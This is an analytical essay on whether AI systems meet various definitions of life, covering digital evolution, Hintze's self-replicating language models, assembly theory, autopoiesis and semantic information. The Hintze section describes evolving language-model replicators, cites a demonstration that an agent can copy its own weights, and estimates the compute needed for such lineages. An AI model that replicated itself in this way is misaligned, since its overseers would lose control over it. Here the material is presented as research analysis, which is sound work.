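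How far the objection applies depends on the property being simulated. A simulated storm isn't wet, but a program that simulates an adding machine does add, and copying seems to be more like addition. When one string overwrites another in the 2024 experiments, the computer's memory actually contains one more copy than before, and some variants leave more copies than others. The evolution in Tierra is therefore genuine, but processor time is only an analogue of the energy in food. A Tierran program does nothing to obtain electricity or repair the chips it runs on. Anyone who thinks life also requires metabolism can accept that the programs evolve and still deny that they are alive.

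Tierra may not meet Ray's own definition of life. He reported open-ended evolution, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call its dynamics "limited but interesting", and the parasites that evolved among its short programs are far less diverse than life on Earth. Because every run has to stop, it is hard to test whether any digital system would keep producing novelty indefinitely.

### Hintze's self-replicating language models

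Hintze tested whether a language model can be a Darwinian replicator. In the basic version, the inherited material, or genome, is a text. An automatic environment, which he calls the box, runs the text as a program that trains a new model to produce the same text. The box then prompts the new model, whose output becomes the genome of the next generation. The text is both the instructions for making the offspring and what the offspring learns to repeat, as with von Neumann's tape. Because a language model draws each piece of text by chance, it sometimes makes mistakes, which are the mutations.

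A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genome. In three successive generations of 20 offspring, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies of their parent. All the others failed to reproduce because nearly any change broke the program, which is the brittleness Ray had worried about. Hintze then added text that has no effect on the program. A misspelling in that text passed to all 20 of the mutant's children, and to all 20 offspring of one of those children, so harmless mutations can be inherited.

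Hintze also gave other models a description of the task. Five of nine flagship models, and two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights, wrote genomes whose offspring also reproduced. None of the 18 mostly smaller models he ran on local hardware did.

#### Selection for copying

To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze started with a deliberately bad one, which copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. In each generation, a hundred replicators received equal amounts of computing power. A replicator that needed less computing power per copy could produce more offspring, and a more accurate one produced more offspring that worked. The next generation was a hundred replicators drawn at random from all the offspring.

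For three generations the population came close to dying out, with only 7 to 12 members able to reproduce. By generation 16, the survivors made exact copies of themselves 92% of the time. Two mutations account for most of the improvement, and all 88 viable members of the final generation had inherited both. Each mutation disabled two genes and happened to make the model better at memorising its genome. The result comes from a single population, but the improvement is large and Hintze traced its cause.

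In an earlier population, Hintze chose parents in proportion to how fast they replicated, regardless of whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. Hintze infers that fitness depends on viable descendants rather than speed, as it does for organisms.

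Selection improved only what it acted on. One lineage carried an abridged short story that had no effect on its success. Over 300 steps the story shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 and lost its title, while the computation needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold. Another lineage carried a table of rules for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze selected for the score, which rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 steps. The same search without a language model did about as well, so the result shows that a language model can carry an evolving solution, but not that it helps find one.

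#### Weights as the genome

Training every offspring from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Hintze tried a version in which the parent's weights are the genome. The model's text copies the weights with small random changes. He evolved 100 populations at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations, selecting for performance at the same block-catching game.

None came close to a perfect score, and average accuracy rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them. Another 12 stopped changing because a mutation had disabled the step that introduces mutations. The resulting perfect copiers took over because none of their offspring were broken. Hintze ran 80 more populations in which exact copies were barred from reproducing, and all of them died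 out.

#### Why exact copying is not evolution

The frozen populations ended up making identical copies, which ordinary file copying does from the start. Hintze cites a 2024 demonstration by Xudong Pan and colleagues that an agent can copy its own weights. Those copies are also identical, so if half of them are later deleted, the remaining half are no different from the deleted ones, and nothing has evolved.

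Evolution needs a continuing source of heritable variation. Suppose two different models copy themselves exactly and compete for the same servers. Selection can favour the better competitor until only its copies remain, but then evolution stops, because exact copying never produces a third model.

Cells can't copy their genomes perfectly. Even after proofreading and repair, a human genome picks up a few errors each time a cell copies it, and reducing them further would take more energy and time. Computers can check a copied file against the original and correct every difference with little energy or time. Hintze concludes that evolution in language models may limit itself, since selection favours accurate copying and perfect copying would leave no new variation to select from.

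A model might get round this by copying its weights exactly and then training the copy further on a collection of text that the model also passes on and alters. Hintze did not test this method, which he calls Lamarckian self-modification, after the old theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquire. He doesn't count it as Darwinian evolution, but that exclusion seems doubtful. If altered text passes to offspring and affects how many copies they leave, the three conditions for natural selection hold, whatever the source of the alterations.

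#### The cost of teaching a real model

All these replicators had learned little beyond their own genomes. The parent in Hintze's last experiment was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models available, with 600 million weights. It generated a large body of text, and a new model that started with random weights learned from that text.

The child learned the genome well. After it was trained on two billion tokens (words or fragments of words), 13 of the 16 offspring genomes sampled from it were viable and 11 were exact copies. It acquired much less of its parent's knowledge, answering 28 of 100 factual questions compared with the parent's 79. On seven standard tests, it kept about 36% of the parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze also followed one line to a grandchild, which was trained on much less text and had no viable offspring. He has therefore shown one good generation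 of copying in a real language model, but not a continuing lineage.

Making the child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, at $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. A better child, trained on five times as much text, would take 10 to 16 days, and a population of 100 such children would take one consumer card about four and a half years. An amateur could not manage that, but a company with thousands of processors could, so computing power is a weaker barrier than the loss of knowledge. It is unclear whether more training would make up for that loss, because a curve that levels off at 41% and a straight line both fit Hintze's data.

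Hintze concludes that his small replicators satisfy the Darwinian definition of life, with the word "chemical" removed, in the way that viruses do. The box runs the programs and samples the text, as a host cell supplies a virus with machinery. The comparison is fair, but people dispute whether viruses are self-sustaining, and the same dispute applies to the replicators. It also doesn't extend to ordinary chatbots, which don't produce offspring. Hintze gives a similar example, a bus timetable that a computer improves by repeated variation and selection but that can't replicate itself.

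### Assembly theory

Assembly theory is meant to detect evolution from the objects it leaves behind, rather than while it happens, as in the experiments above. *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* (Sharma, Czégel and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a complicated object might form once by accident, but many identical copies of it need an explanation.

Assembly theory measures an object's complexity by its assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to make it from basic parts, reusing anything already made. To make the word BANANA, we can join N and A into NA, join B and A into BA, add NA to get BANA, and add NA again. That takes four steps, compared with five if we attach one letter at a time. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and diethyl phthalate, a common ingredient of plastics, has an index of 8.

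The total assembly of a sample combines this index with the number of copies:

A = Σ exp(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1)/N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is its number of copies and N is the total number of objects in the sample. Suppose a sample of 1,000 molecules includes 100 copies of one kind. If that kind has an index of 5, it adds about 15 to the sum. If it has an index of 15, it adds about 324,000. A kind of molecule with only one copy adds nothing, however complex it is.

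Chemists can estimate the index from the way a molecule breaks up in a mass spectrometer, and *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices* (2025) describes this as a new approach to detecting life. A probe could use it without knowing what an alien organism is made of. In 2021 Stuart Marshall and colleagues found molecules with an index above about 15 only in samples from living things. The threshold may not hold in general, because Robert Hazen and colleagues later calculated that some mineral ions, which form without life, are as complex by this measure as large biological molecules.

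Hector Zenil and his colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity* (2024), arguing that the index is in effect a measure of compression. Zip programs also exploit repetition, saving space by referring back to pieces that have already appeared. In *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024), they add that no measure of an object in isolation can characterise selection, which depends on how things interact with their surroundings, for example by competing for resources.

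Sharma and colleagues answer part of this in advance. They say that the index alone can't detect selection, that the evidence comes from combining it with the number of copies, and that they don't model the differences in function that selection might act on. *Assembly Theory*, a largely sympathetic assessment, grants that the theory is not specifically about Darwinian evolution. Zenil's second objection therefore seems right about the 2023 paper's title, which claims that the theory "explains" selection. A high value can be evidence that something favoured one product over many others, without showing what favoured it or why. The similarity to compression is less damaging, since a detector can be useful without being mathematically new.

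### Being alive and being a product of life

A detector of this kind can't distinguish organisms from the things they make. A factory's identical computer chips would score very highly, though nobody would call a chip an organism. *The Physics of Causation* (2026), a newer statement of the theory, applies the measure to "living (or intelligent) objects" as if they were one category.

Walker, who helped to develop assembly theory, accepts the result. She uses "life" for everything that only evolution and selection can produce, and "alive" for things that are actively carrying out evolution and selection. By these definitions, a dead cat is life but not alive. Pencils, satellites and artificial intelligence are life too. Walker writes that technology "is not artificially replacing life — it is life". ChatGPT could not exist without the earlier evolution of human language, just as ravens could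 not exist without that of feathers. Ravens and ChatGPT both belong to a line of descent that goes back about 3.8 billion years.

This claim about where AI comes from is hard to dispute, but it gives a language model the same status as a pencil. People usually want to know whether an AI system is alive, which is a separate question under Walker's own distinction. A stored file of weights is a product of life, but it is inactive. A chatbot is active when it answers questions, but answering doesn't produce offspring that vary. Hintze's replicators come closest to being alive in Walker's sense, but only while the box keeps running them.

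Mules are still a difficult case. They count as "life" for Walker because only evolution could produce them, but a mule doesn't obviously carry out evolution, so it is less clear that it counts as "alive". The selection of antibodies in its immune system might qualify, though that is an odd reason to call a mule alive. Ancestry and reproduction can't explain why a live mule is alive and a dead cat isn't, since the cat came from a breeding population and the mule never belonged to one. The obvious difference is that the mule's body is still maintaining itself.

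## Life as self-production

A definition of life based on self-maintenance can count mules as alive even though they are usually sterile. Maturana and Varela proposed the best-known definition of this kind, autopoiesis, in 1972. In *A Factory that Makes Itself*, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer divides most scientific accounts of what life is into lists of ingredients and lists of characteristics, such as growth and homeostasis. Maturana and Varela instead described how an organism's processes depend on one another, whatever the organism is made of.

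### Autopoiesis and allopoiesis

On their definition, an autopoietic machine is a network of processes that produce components, and those components do two things:

- Through their interactions, they continuously regenerate the network that produced them.
- They make the machine a distinct unit in space by determining where the network ends.

In a bacterium, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, calls these two processes self-production and self-individuation. If the membrane bursts, the enzymes drift apart and stop making its molecules.

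An allopoietic machine makes something other than itself. Connor and Defant (2026), in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, give the example of a car factory, which produces cars, not more factories. The Encyclopaedia Autopoietica, an online reference work, applies the term to any system whose operation results in something other than the maintenance of its own organisation. By that standard, von Neumann's machine is allopoietic even though it reproduces, because it builds a second machine and does not repair itself.

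Maturana and Varela held that autopoiesis in physical space is both necessary and sufficient for life. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* adds that autopoiesis doesn't come in degrees. Human red blood cells make this second claim hard to accept, because they metabolise for about four months but have no nucleus or ribosomes and so can't replace their proteins. Even if a red blood cell is only a part of a living thing, it still maintains itself to some extent.

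### The 1974 simulation

In *Autopoiesis* (1974), Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe illustrated the idea with a computer simulation of what they considered a minimal case. It has three kinds of particle on a square grid: a plentiful substrate, a catalyst, and links. It works like this:

1. Particles move at random into neighbouring squares.
2. When two substrate particles come close to the catalyst, they fuse into a link. The catalyst does not change.
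3. Links that meet can bond, each with at most two others, so they form chains.
4. Sometimes a chain closes into a ring around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through this membrane, but the catalyst and loose links can't.
5. Any link may decay into two substrate particles. If it was part of the membrane, it leaves a gap.
6. Loose links inside the membrane drift into the gap and bond there, which repairs it.

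The membrane lasts because the catalyst keeps making spare links, and the links stay nearby because the membrane holds them in. Without the catalyst, gaps in the membrane would go unfilled and it would fall apart.

*Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) reports that the 1974 illustrations were drawn by hand from the printout of a FORTRAN program, and reproduces them with new code based closely on Varela's algorithm. The 1974 paper left out one of the original program's rules, however. In 1997 Barry McMullin and Varela reported that without this rule, loose links tended to bond with one another before they could reach a gap.

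A more serious difficulty is that nothing in the simulation makes the catalyst, so the network does not produce one of its own essential components. The catalyst never decays, so it remains available to the membrane indefinitely. An enzyme in a real cell wears out, and the cell has to make another.

### Gliders in the Game of Life

Beer has tested the definition on something even simpler, a glider in the Game of Life. The game, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on. A square that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The squares themselves don't move, so the glider lasts only because some squares keep turning off and others turn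 on in the same arrangement.

Beer treats each update of a square as a process that produces, destroys or maintains something. Each result helps determine what happens to neighbouring squares at the next step, so he can draw a link from each process to those it enables. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul give the whole network, allowing for anything that might surround the glider. It has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Of these processes, 32 produce waste that the glider leaves behind, and the others form a closed network. From the links alone, the researchers could reconstruct the glider's 16 possible configurations (two shapes, their mirror images, and four directions of travel).

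Beer also counts 17 "off" squares as part of the glider, and argues that it meets both of Maturana and Varela's conditions. The glider is fragile. Beer and colleagues counted every possible arrangement of a glider and the two layers of squares around it, and their figures imply that the glider survives the next step in about one in 790 of these arrangements.

But patterns that never change qualify too. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) notes that Beer reached the same conclusion about the block, a two-by-two group of "on" squares. Each square has exactly three neighbours that are on, so it stays on. The block qualifies only because staying on counts as a process of maintenance. An ion in a salt crystal also stays in place because of its neighbours, so the same reasoning would seem to make a crystal autopoietic.

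This suggests that the definition needs a stricter notion of production. Gliders are more convincing than blocks because their parts are replaced, but replacing them takes no energy. Beer uses the glider as a toy model and doesn't claim it is alive, since for Maturana and Varela a living thing must be autopoietic in the physical world.

### Gánti's chemoton

Gánti's chemoton has the chemistry that the glider lacks. It is a design for a minimal cell in which three sets of reactions supply one another:

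- The metabolism is a cycle of reactions that takes in nutrients, makes more of its own ingredients, and produces raw materials for the template and the membrane.
- The template is a long molecule that assembles copies of itself from some of those raw materials. Each unit it adds releases a by-product.
- The membrane grows when that by-product combines with another raw material from the metabolism.

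The membrane therefore can't outgrow the template. Gánti used this to explain why the cell divides without any machinery for dividing. Suppose the chemoton starts as a sphere and doubles both its contents and its membrane. A sphere with twice the surface area has 2√2, or about 2.8, times the volume, so the doubled contents can't fill it. Two spheres of the original size would use exactly twice the membrane and hold twice the contents.

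Autopoiesis does not require a template, so it permits life without heredity. Gánti required one, but he separated what makes an individual alive from what a population needs to evolve, so a sterile mule can count as alive. Gánti's chemoton remains a design. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe in *A Matter of Time* that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch.

### Closure of constraints

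In 2015 the biologist Maël Montévil and the philosopher Matteo Mossio proposed a more general account, which doesn't mention membranes or templates. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) quotes their starting point, a distinction between constraints and processes, by which they mean all the changes going on in a system away from equilibrium. Their formal conditions come to this:

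- A structure C constrains a process on some time scale if the process runs differently with C than without it, and if the relevant features of C stay the same on that time scale.
- A constraint C₁ depends on another, C₂, if C₂ constrains a process that produces or repairs C₁.
- A set of constraints has closure if every member depends on at least one other member, and at least one other member depends on it.

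The main constraints in a bacterium meet these conditions:

| Constraint | Process it channels | Constraints that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | Joining amino acids into proteins | RNA polymerase, repair enzymes, transport proteins |
| RNA polymerase | Copying genes into RNA | Ribosomes, which are partly RNA |
| DNA | Setting the order of units in that RNA | Ribosomes, and every protein in the table |
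| Repair enzymes | Replacing damaged bases | DNA |
| Membrane and its transport proteins | Letting nutrients in and keeping large molecules from escaping | All the others |

The time scale matters because every constraint is also a product. An *E. coli* ribosome joins roughly 15 amino acids a second, so it finishes a protein of 300 amino acids in about 20 seconds, but the ribosome itself lasts for hours. We can therefore treat it as fixed while it makes that protein, although over many generations the bacteria have to build new ribosomes.

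A cell with closure still depends on things outside it. A bacterium needs sugar, for example, though the sugar does not depend on the bacterium. Not everything in a cell belongs to the closed set, either. In a rich broth, a bacterium can lose its flagellum, the rotating tail it swims with, without harm. Where food is scarce, the other parts depend on the flagellum to bring the cell to food. Some philosophers also derive norms from closure, on the grounds that a part can fail to do what the rest depends on.

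*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) points out that constraints turn into processes on longer time scales, and proposes mapping only which processes enable which. This avoids having to choose a time scale, but it also includes many non-living things. The paper acknowledges that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle close a loop of processes without necessarily closing a loop of constraints. A candle flame, for instance, doesn't make the wick that draws up its wax. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) treats closing a loop of constraints as the step "from a flame to a cell".

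### Kauffman's cycle

Kauffman arrived at a similar idea by asking where work comes from. He defines work as the release of energy into a few degrees of freedom, the independent ways something can move. If gunpowder explodes on a flat plate beside a cannonball, the ball hardly moves and nearly all the energy is lost as heat. Inside a cannon, the gas can expand only along the barrel, so it drives the ball out.

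But making the cannon also took work. Work needs constraints, and building constraints usually takes work. Engineers supply the constraints for a car, while a cell builds its own. In Kauffman's simplest example, a process constrained by A builds B, a process constrained by B builds C, and a process constrained by C builds A. Together the three constraints rebuild the whole set for as long as energy and materials flow in, though none of them builds itself.

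Kauffman thinks this also completes Schrödinger's account of how organisms stay ordered. A constrained release of energy produces entropy more slowly, which gives the cell time to export it. The delay seems less important than the work the cell does in the meantime, such as making an enzyme or mending a membrane. A cannonball's energy also turns into heat when the ball lands, so delay alone does not reduce the total entropy produced.

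In a piece for the website Edge, Kauffman says that physics contains only happenings, whereas we say that a bacterium swimming towards glucose does something. He asks what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, and calls such a system an autonomous agent. He tentatively answers that it must be able to replicate and to perform a thermodynamic work cycle, which means doing work and returning to a state from which it can do more. A petrol engine performs work cycles but doesn't replicate, so it doesn't qualify.

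The requirement to replicate seems too strict for agency. Worker ants in many species are completely sterile, yet they forage and defend the nest. Kauffman, who says he is not sure of his answer, also says that all free-living organisms are autonomous agents. He could keep both this claim and the requirement by asking only that an agent belong to a kind that replicates, but then a sterile ant would be an agent partly because other ants reproduce.

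### Rosen's loop

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had been trying since 1958 to describe this kind of circle mathematically. He borrowed two terms from Aristotle. The material cause of a change is the stuff that changes, and its efficient cause is whatever brings the change about. In a reaction inside a cell, the reacting molecules are the material cause and the enzyme is the efficient cause. Rosen called a system closed to efficient causation if it makes all the efficient causes it needs. Such a system can still take in food, which is a material cause.

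He wrote this as three functions:

f(A) = B
Φ(B) = f
β(f) = Φ

The metabolism f turns materials A into products B. Metabolic machinery wears out, so a repair system Φ uses the products to replace it. The repair system also wears out, and β replaces it. Something must then replace β, and so on without end. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) explains that Rosen stopped this regress by letting B do the job of β.

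A product can act as a function if only one possible repair system would turn B into f. B and f together then determine Φ, so B serves as a rule that leads from f to Φ. This uniqueness is a strong assumption, and *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) points out that, contrary to Rosen's suggestion, it does not follow from the rest of the model. The paper proposes treating it as a postulate about living things. The equations also don't identify which molecules play the part of β.

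### Whether closure can be computed

In his 1991 book *Life Itself*, Rosen concluded that organisms are not machines and that no computer could fully simulate one. *Closing the Loop* (2024) notes that he never used the word "computable" there. He wrote of what is "simulable", by which he meant that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can evaluate it. His argument ran roughly as follows:

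1. Every model of a machine is simulable.
2. To evaluate a model, a computer must work out each function from others that it already has.
3. In a system closed to efficient causation, f comes from Φ, Φ from β, and β from the products of f, so none of them comes first.
4. An organism is closed to efficient causation, so it has a model that no computer can evaluate, and it is not a machine.

The third step does not establish the fourth, because computers routinely handle circular definitions. For example, x = cos x defines x in terms of itself, and anyone can solve it by entering a number into a calculator set to radians and pressing the cosine key until the display settles at about 0.739. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) expresses closure of constraints in the same form, as a state that the system's own operation turns back into itself.

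Mossio and two colleagues offered a counter-example in 2009. They wrote Rosen's equations in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which a function can take itself as an input, and found an expression that satisfies all of them. A Turing machine can evaluate anything that the lambda calculus can. *Integral Biomathics* also reports that some critics studied Rosen's central proof and concluded that it is wrong.

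Rosen's model may itself be faulty. According to *Replication via Invalidating the Applicability of the Fixed Point Theorem* (2008), some of the functions he assumed can't exist in ordinary set theory, because they lead to a contradiction like Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. One way to avoid the contradiction is to use a theory that allows sets to contain themselves. If the paper is right, the problem comes from Rosen's choice of mathematics and isn't evidence that cells do something computers can't.

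Rosen still has defenders. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) maintains that closure is all or nothing, and that adding mechanical parts never produces it. The paper compares this to approximating a curve with shorter and shorter straight lines, which stay straight however short they get. This comparison weakens the argument considerably, because most simulations only need to approximate a curve as closely as we like. *Closing the Loop* interprets Rosen's argument as aimed at models that run one step at a time, and suggests representing the loop as several machines that exchange messages. But one ordinary computer can imitate several by taking their steps in turn, as long as each step is computable.

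López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that the circle unfolds in time, which seems to be the most useful observation in this dispute. A ribosome that exists now helps to make an RNA polymerase, which later helps to make another ribosome. No two things have to produce each other at the same moment, so a step-by-step simulation can easily follow the sequence.

People still disagree about whether the lambda-calculus expression captures what Rosen meant or only fits his equations. The answer has limited bearing on AI. Even if Rosen's critics are right, programs could still fail to be self-producing, because even a perfect simulation of a cell wouldn't repair the computer that runs it. If Rosen is right about simulation, that would not rule out building a closed system from unfamiliar materials. He warned that inanimate systems can also show any given property of an organism.

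### Boden on metabolism

The philosopher Margaret Boden reached a firmer conclusion about programs without relying on computability. In "Is Metabolism Necessary?" (1999), she distinguished three things that the word "metabolism" might mean:

- A thing may simply depend on energy. A running program does, and so does a candle flame.
- It may also store energy and budget it among its activities. A robot that monitors its battery and returns to a charger does this.
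- It may use its budgeted energy to build and maintain its own body, through many chemical exchanges that keep one another in balance. Organisms do this.

Boden argued that life requires metabolism in the third sense. Virtual creatures such as Tierra's programs don't qualify, because they have no bodies to build. Boden also excluded robots that aren't made of biochemicals, even if they manage their own batteries. An agent that had to earn money to pay for its computing would metabolize only in something like her second sense, because paying an electricity bill does not build a body.

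Her argument won't persuade anyone who defines life by evolution alone, because it assumes that metabolism is part of what we mean by life, but it is a good reply to the claim that a program metabolises because it uses power. Her case for excluding robots is weaker. If a robot extracted its own materials and replaced all its own parts, the objection that its chemistry was too simple would look like a prediction about which materials can support self-maintenance.

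### Four cases

The table applies these accounts to two familiar non-AI cases and two candidates from AI.

| System | Makes its working parts | Makes its boundary | Closure of constraints | Metabolism in Boden's third sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Keeps up its hot gases, but doesn't make the wick | Has an edge but no membrane | No | No |
| Virus | No, the host cell makes them | Its proteins form a coat, but the host makes those proteins | No | No |
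| Stored file of weights | No | No | No | No |
| Data centre with its staff | Staff replace parts that other firms make | Staff maintain a building that others built | Only as part of a much larger system | Only the staff |

A virus fails every test here, although it evolves. Anyone who thinks viruses are alive therefore has a reason to doubt these accounts. An infected cell is a better candidate, since its ribosomes and membrane still work, but part of its activity now goes into making viruses, and it may burst when they leave.

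The file of weights fails for a different reason from the flame. A flame goes out unless it keeps replacing itself, whereas a file stays intact without doing anything. When a computer loads the weights, they meet the first condition for being a constraint, because they channel its calculations without being used up. But those calculations normally produce text, and they don't repair the weights or the chips.

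A data centre looks more promising because people maintain it. Technicians replace failed drives, and managers buy electricity. A model's weights may also have a place in the loop, if customers pay to use the model and the company spends the money on new processors. But to close the loop, we would have to include the factories that make the processors, the power stations, and the farms that feed the technicians, which amounts to much of an industrial economy. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied autopoiesis to social systems. Even if he was right, the things a society depends on need not be autopoietic themselves, just as a ribosome in a living bacterium is not itself alive.

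### Do language models come close?

Hintze, by contrast, says that language models "come close" to autopoiesis because they already write code and training data that people use to train and run language models. He calls this a first step towards producing their own components. He counts the file that stores a model as its boundary, though the model did not build that file.

The code and data that an AI model writes usually go into building a different model, while the model that wrote them keeps the same weights. If the new model is similar, this looks more like reproduction than self-maintenance, and if it isn't, it looks like a factory making a product. The parts of an AI system that wear out are its hardware, and text alone can't replace a failed processor.

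The end of a file is also a weak kind of boundary, since it only marks where the computer should stop reading. If someone joined two files of model weights and recorded where each began, both models would run as before. A cell membrane, by contrast, keeps in the molecules that rebuild it, so removing the membrane destroys the process that made it.

It would be more accurate to say that language models are becoming parts of a network that produces language models. That network includes engineers, companies and chip factories, and it could come closer to producing itself if machines took over more of their work. Self-production by the network would give no particular reason to call one running model autopoietic.

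### A program that is supposed to produce itself

Connor and Defant classify language models as allopoietic, because an external objective shapes them and they produce something other than themselves. They argue that another program, Minary, is autopoietic. Connor's company, Autopoetic, supported the work, and Minary is the subject of a patent application.

Minary combines the judgements of several evaluators. At each step, they all receive the same random signals on a few topics. Each evaluator subtracts its own fixed competence on a topic from the signal, adds a correction stored from earlier steps, and averages the results. The program then compares each evaluator's average with the group's and adjusts the stored corrections slightly to reduce the difference.

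In one of their examples, three evaluators give averages of 0.133, 0.033 and −0.067. The group's average is 0.033, so the differences used for the adjustment are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. If every signal had been 0.2 higher, all four averages would have risen by 0.2 and the adjustments would have been the same. Because the signals always cancel out in this way, Connor and Defant conclude that the corrections come entirely from the system's internal dynamics, so the system "produces itself" while still responding to its surroundings.

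They anticipate the objection that changing some numbers is not the same as a cell making proteins. They answer that the components of a computation are its states, and that Minary continually regenerates the states that give it its identity. They say that if self-production required a program to make its own code or hardware, no program could qualify.

The mathematics appears sound, but it proves less than the paper claims. Maturana and Varela require the components to regenerate the network of processes that produced them. Minary's corrections don't regenerate the evaluators, their competences or the rule that updates the corrections, all of which come from outside. By the paper's convergence theorem, the corrections settle into the same statistical pattern whatever values they start from, so if someone set them all to zero, the program would restore that pattern. By contrast, a cell that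 lost all its enzymes could not make new ones, because it needs enzymes to make them.

Connor and Defant may be right that a stricter standard excludes every running program, but that is a reason to doubt that programs can be autopoietic, not to relax the standard. A program could in principle come closer than Minary does, for example if some of its processes decayed and others rebuilt them. The 1974 simulation already did this for its membrane, though not for its catalyst. Even a fully autopoietic program would not be alive on Maturana and Varela's account, which requires autopoiesis in physical space. Dorin (1996) accepts the same requirement in *Computer Based Life* when he asks whether programs can live. To meet it, a program would have to counteract the decay of the machine it runs on.

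## Measuring what a system needs to persist

Autopoiesis and closure of constraints are conditions that a thing either meets or fails, and applying them to something unfamiliar takes a lot of judgement. Two theories are attempts to replace some of that judgement with calculation. The theory of semantic information measures how much a system's survival depends on its information about its surroundings. The free energy principle starts from the fact that a thing persists and derives that, in a sense, the thing behaves as if it were drawing conclusions about the world.

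### Information that a system needs

Shannon's measure counts every correlation equally. The state of a bird's brain may carry information about where it hid its seeds and about the lichen on a nearby rock, but only the seeds will get it through the winter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs, as a matter of cause and effect, to go on existing. They find it with a procedure that can be run on a computer model:

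1. Choose a system, its surroundings, a length of time, and the probability of each combination of starting states.
2. Let everything run for that time and measure how well the system has survived.
3. Go back to the start and scramble the correlation between the system and its surroundings, leaving the laws that govern them alone.
4. Run it again. The drop in survival is the value of the information.
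5. Try partial scrambling, and find the least correlation that preserves survival in full. This is the amount of semantic information.

Viability is a system's capacity to stay within the range of states in which it continues to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure it as the negative entropy of the system's state at the end of the chosen time:

V = −S = Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each state the system might be in by then. They chose entropy because very few arrangements of matter are alive. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* cell have about 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements for every one that makes a living cell, so a system whose state could be almost anything is almost certainly dead. Negative entropy here describes the organism's own state, whereas Schrödinger used the term for something an organism draws from its surroundings.

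### A worked case

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right of a simple system, and the system has time to try only one side. If it eats, it ends up in its single living state. If it doesn't, it dies and ends up in one of 1,024 equally likely dead states.

If the system's internal state always matches the position of the food, it has one bit of information about that position. It then always eats, so its final state is certain and has zero entropy.

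After scrambling, the internal state still points left half the time and right half the time, but no longer has anything to do with the food. The system survives with probability ½, and each dead state has probability 1/2,048. The entropy is now

S = ½ log₂ 2 + 1,024 × (1/2,048) × log₂ 2,048 = 0.5 + 5.5 = 6 bits

Viability has fallen from 0 to −6, so one bit of correlation accounts for six bits of viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this ratio the thermodynamic multiplier. By Landauer's reasoning, the minimum work needed to acquire one bit could instead have lowered the system's entropy by one bit. Here, using that work to acquire the information could yield six times as much viability.

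Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider a system with another 1,000 bits of information that do not affect its survival. Scrambling those bits would not harm the system, so it still has only one bit of semantic information.

In one computer model, food appears at random in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat anything within one place of itself, so it gains nothing by telling the middle three places apart. Knowing only whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or nearby takes about 1.37 bits and keeps it alive just as well.

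The full information raised this agent's viability by 22.1 bits. When Kolchinsky and Wolpert made the agent run away from the food, the same information lowered its viability by 13.7 bits, so it would have done better knowing nothing. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, similarly construct controllers with identical information profiles but opposite results. They conclude that the kind of regulation they study requires information, but that measuring information flow alone can't detect life or agency. Semantic information improves on such measures because it includes what the information does for the system.

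### How far the result depends on the set-up

Small changes to the description of the food example alter the value of the information a great deal:

| Change to the case | Entropy with the information | Entropy without it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| About a million dead states (2²⁰) | 0 bits | 11 bits | 11 bits |
| Only one dead state | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
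| The system's reserves outlast the chosen time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The chosen time is longer than any such system lives | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| The food is always on the left | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The number of dead states depends partly on how finely we describe a corpse. If there is only one, a system that is certain to die has the same viability as one that is certain to live. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee life, and that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They suggest measuring viability instead by the probability that the system is in a viable state. In the food example, this probability would fall from 1 to ½ regardless of the number of dead states. But this measure requires a list of the viable states, which nobody can produce even for a bacterium.

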